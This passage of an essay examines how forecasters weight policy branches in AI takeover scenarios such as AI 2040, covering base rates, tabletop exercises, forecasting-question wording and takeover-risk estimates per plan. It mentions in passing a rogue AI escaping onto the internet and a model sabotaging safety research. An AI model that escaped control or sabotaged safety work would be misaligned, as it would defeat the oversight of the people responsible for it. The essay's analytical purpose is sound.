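A forecaster can use analogies like these to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate, but her starting estimate depends on which cases she counts. People remember treaties better than failed proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union would not accept. A list made from memory will therefore usually overstate the success rate. A simple rule for small samples is to estimate the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). With three successes in three cases, the estimate is 80 per cent. If the forecaster then remembers three failures, making six cases, it falls to 50 per cent.

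The probability given to nationalization depends just as much on the choice of cases. Forecasters will look to the Atomic Energy Act if they think of AI as a weapon, and to Boeing if they think of it as an industry.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project had run about 100 tabletop exercises by July 2026. In roughly ten of them, the organisers told players at the start that the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. These runs may help estimate how well the plan would work, but they can't show how likely the two governments are to agree, because the organisers supplied the agreement.

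Kokotajlo recalled that about four of the other games ended with an international agreement that had shut down most of the world's data centres. That is about 4 per cent of roughly 100 games, which is within the authors' range for Plan A, but the match is probably a coincidence. In those games a rogue AI had already escaped and was hiding on the internet, so the players were responding to a disaster that *AI 2040* is meant to prevent. Four cases in about 100 games are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, even if every game were independent and realistic.

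Asking a large group of outside forecasters would be a useful check on a branch's probability, since the group would include people who don't share the scenario writer's outlook. Scenario writers can look for outside estimates from, for example, Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. However, it is difficult to write a question about government reaction that means the same thing as a branch.

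The events of 2026 show how hard it is to word these forecasting questions. Anthropic, not the government, withdrew its models from everyone in June, so the answer to a question about whether the American government would take a leading AI model off the market by the end of the year would depend on the exact wording. The September dialogue between the United States and China might count as an agreement on AI, though it limits nothing. A seizure would probably count as nationalization, but the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner expects might not.

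Most such questions also mix the government's reaction with the speed of AI progress. The chance that Washington orders a halt by 2028 is

P(halt by 2028) = P(alarm by 2028) × P(halt | alarm)

If only an alarm would lead to a halt, a 5 per cent forecast of a halt could come from a 10 per cent chance of an alarm and a 50 per cent chance of a halt after one, or from a 50 per cent chance of an alarm and a 10 per cent chance of a halt after one. Two forecasters could give the same answer while disagreeing widely about the branch weight, which is the chance of a halt after an alarm. A scenario writer needs that weight, so the question has to be conditional. For example, forecasters could be asked whether the government would restrict a company's internal use of a model within three months of published evidence that the model had sabotaged safety research.

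In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast AI progress that year in four areas: benchmark scores, revenues, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. None of these is a government decision, although public opinion comes closest. A similar survey about licences, contracts and treaties would give later versions of the plan odds a firmer basis.

### What can go wrong with branch weights

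Forecasters have to divide the future into branches before they can assign probabilities, and how they divide it affects which branch comes out most likely. Plan D is the most likely in the table partly because the table splits moderate slowdowns into C and C+. A single plan called "slow down somewhat without attacking China" would have a range of 18 to 45 per cent, and for some authors it might be more likely than the race. Each author's odds would stay the same, but a reader who remembered only the most likely plan would come away with a different impression.

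The branches can also follow one another. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a government might choose Plan B, C or D from the start, or fall back on it after talks with China failed. A president who opened negotiations, saw them collapse and then let one lab slow down for two months would have tried Plan A and carried out Plan C. This affects the weighted sum because Lifland's outcome estimates are for plans that a government attempts, whereas the odds are for plans that happen. If a forecaster gives Plan A a 15 per cent weight that includes attempts that fail within months, multiplying it by 72 per cent gives too optimistic a result.

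*AI 2040* describes Plan A, the favoured plan, at length and year by year, but gives the other plans only short stories, so readers may come away thinking that the verified slowdown is likelier than the paper estimates. The extra detail doesn't seem to have raised the paper's own estimate, since the low and high ends of Plan A's probability range are each the lowest of any plan or tied for the lowest.

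Hope can still influence a forecast less obviously. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", and few people would campaign for a plan they thought had a one in a thousand chance, so its advocates have a reason to avoid very low estimates. Those who give Plan D high odds also have a motive, because an alarming default makes the alternative more urgent. Neither motive proves that the numbers are biased, and forecasters have published figures that weaken their own case, including Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead.

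Readers may confuse the chance that a plan happens with the chance that it works. Hamamoto admits that the first version of his guide presented 42 per cent as the team's estimated chance of success. That figure is Lifland's median chance of a great future if the government attempts Plan A. Multiplying it by the team's odds that the plan happens gives a chance of about 1 to 6 per cent of reaching a great future by that route. Hamamoto is a careful consultant who set out to explain the scenario, so politicians and journalists will probably make the same mistake.

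Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including, according to 80,000 Hours, Vice President JD Vance. If the race ending frightens officials into restraining the companies, the forecast will look too pessimistic because it helped prevent that ending. If it persuades them that China will race whatever they do, it may help bring that ending about. Ngo has made this complaint about the team's work. Kokotajlo answered on Lawfare that Washington already thinks in terms of a race, and that he wants to start from there and show officials a way out. Both could be right, since the forecast may affect different readers differently.

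This feedback makes it hard to judge the probabilities afterwards. An author can reduce the problem by stating whether a probability already includes the effect of publication. *AI 2040* doesn't state this for its probabilities. It would matter for Plan A, because the scenario was written to make that plan more likely.

### Why rough numbers may still be worth having

Forecasters who don't give a rough number usually use a word instead, such as Aschenbrenner's "inevitable". Readers can't tell whether that means 80 per cent or 99, so they can't tell how surprised Aschenbrenner should be if the labs are still separate at the end of 2028. Larsen's 50 per cent for Plan D and Lifland's 25 per cent can be compared with each other and, eventually, with events. If Plan D happens, the outcome will favour Larsen's estimate over Lifland's by two to one, and if it doesn't, it will favour Lifland's by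 three to two. That would be some evidence of who has the better judgement, but a single event can't settle the question.

Numbers also help people decide where to work, and here the weights do something that the outcome estimates cannot. Lifland's outcomes are enough to rank the plans, since Plan A beats Plan D whatever their odds. They don't show whether a person should spend the next year promoting Plan A or making Plan D less dangerous. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from D to A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points (72 − 25 = 47 per cent of one point). Suppose a research programme could instead raise the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D from 25 to 35 per cent. The value of that programme depends on how likely Plan D is:

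| Weight on Plan D | Gain from making Plan D safer | Shift from D to A needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Larsen) | 5 points | 10.6 points |
| 30% (Kokotajlo, July) | 3 points | 6.4 points |
| 20% (Kokotajlo, August) | 2 points | 4.3 points |

Someone who accepts Larsen's probability has a strong reason to work on safety inside the racing companies. Kokotajlo's August figure makes political work look better, because a much smaller shift in the odds would do as much good.

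This kind of reasoning had already led Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, to a different emphasis. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in October 2025, nine months before *AI 2040*, set out an earlier version of the plans, defined mainly by how much political will each requires. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. After considering how likely each plan was as well as its risk, he concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend most on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

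Greenblatt later co-wrote a scenario that recommends Plan A. The two positions are consistent because they are meant for different people. A president can choose among the plans, so she should judge them by their outcomes, and the odds that a president will choose Plan A are of little use to her. An engineer at an AI company has no such choice and has to prepare for the likely plans.

The probabilities can guide a decision even if they are wrong by a fair margin, as long as the error doesn't change the decision. In the example above, changing Plan D's weight from 28 to 30 per cent makes little difference, but changing it from 20 to 50 makes a great deal. Forecasters therefore gain more from narrowing large disagreements than from making any one estimate more precise. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a public graph of how his median AI timeline has moved, from 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*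 to 2030 in late 2025 and back to about 2028. A similar graph of the plan odds, marked with the event behind each change, would show whether the forecasters react to governments consistently or only to the latest alarm.
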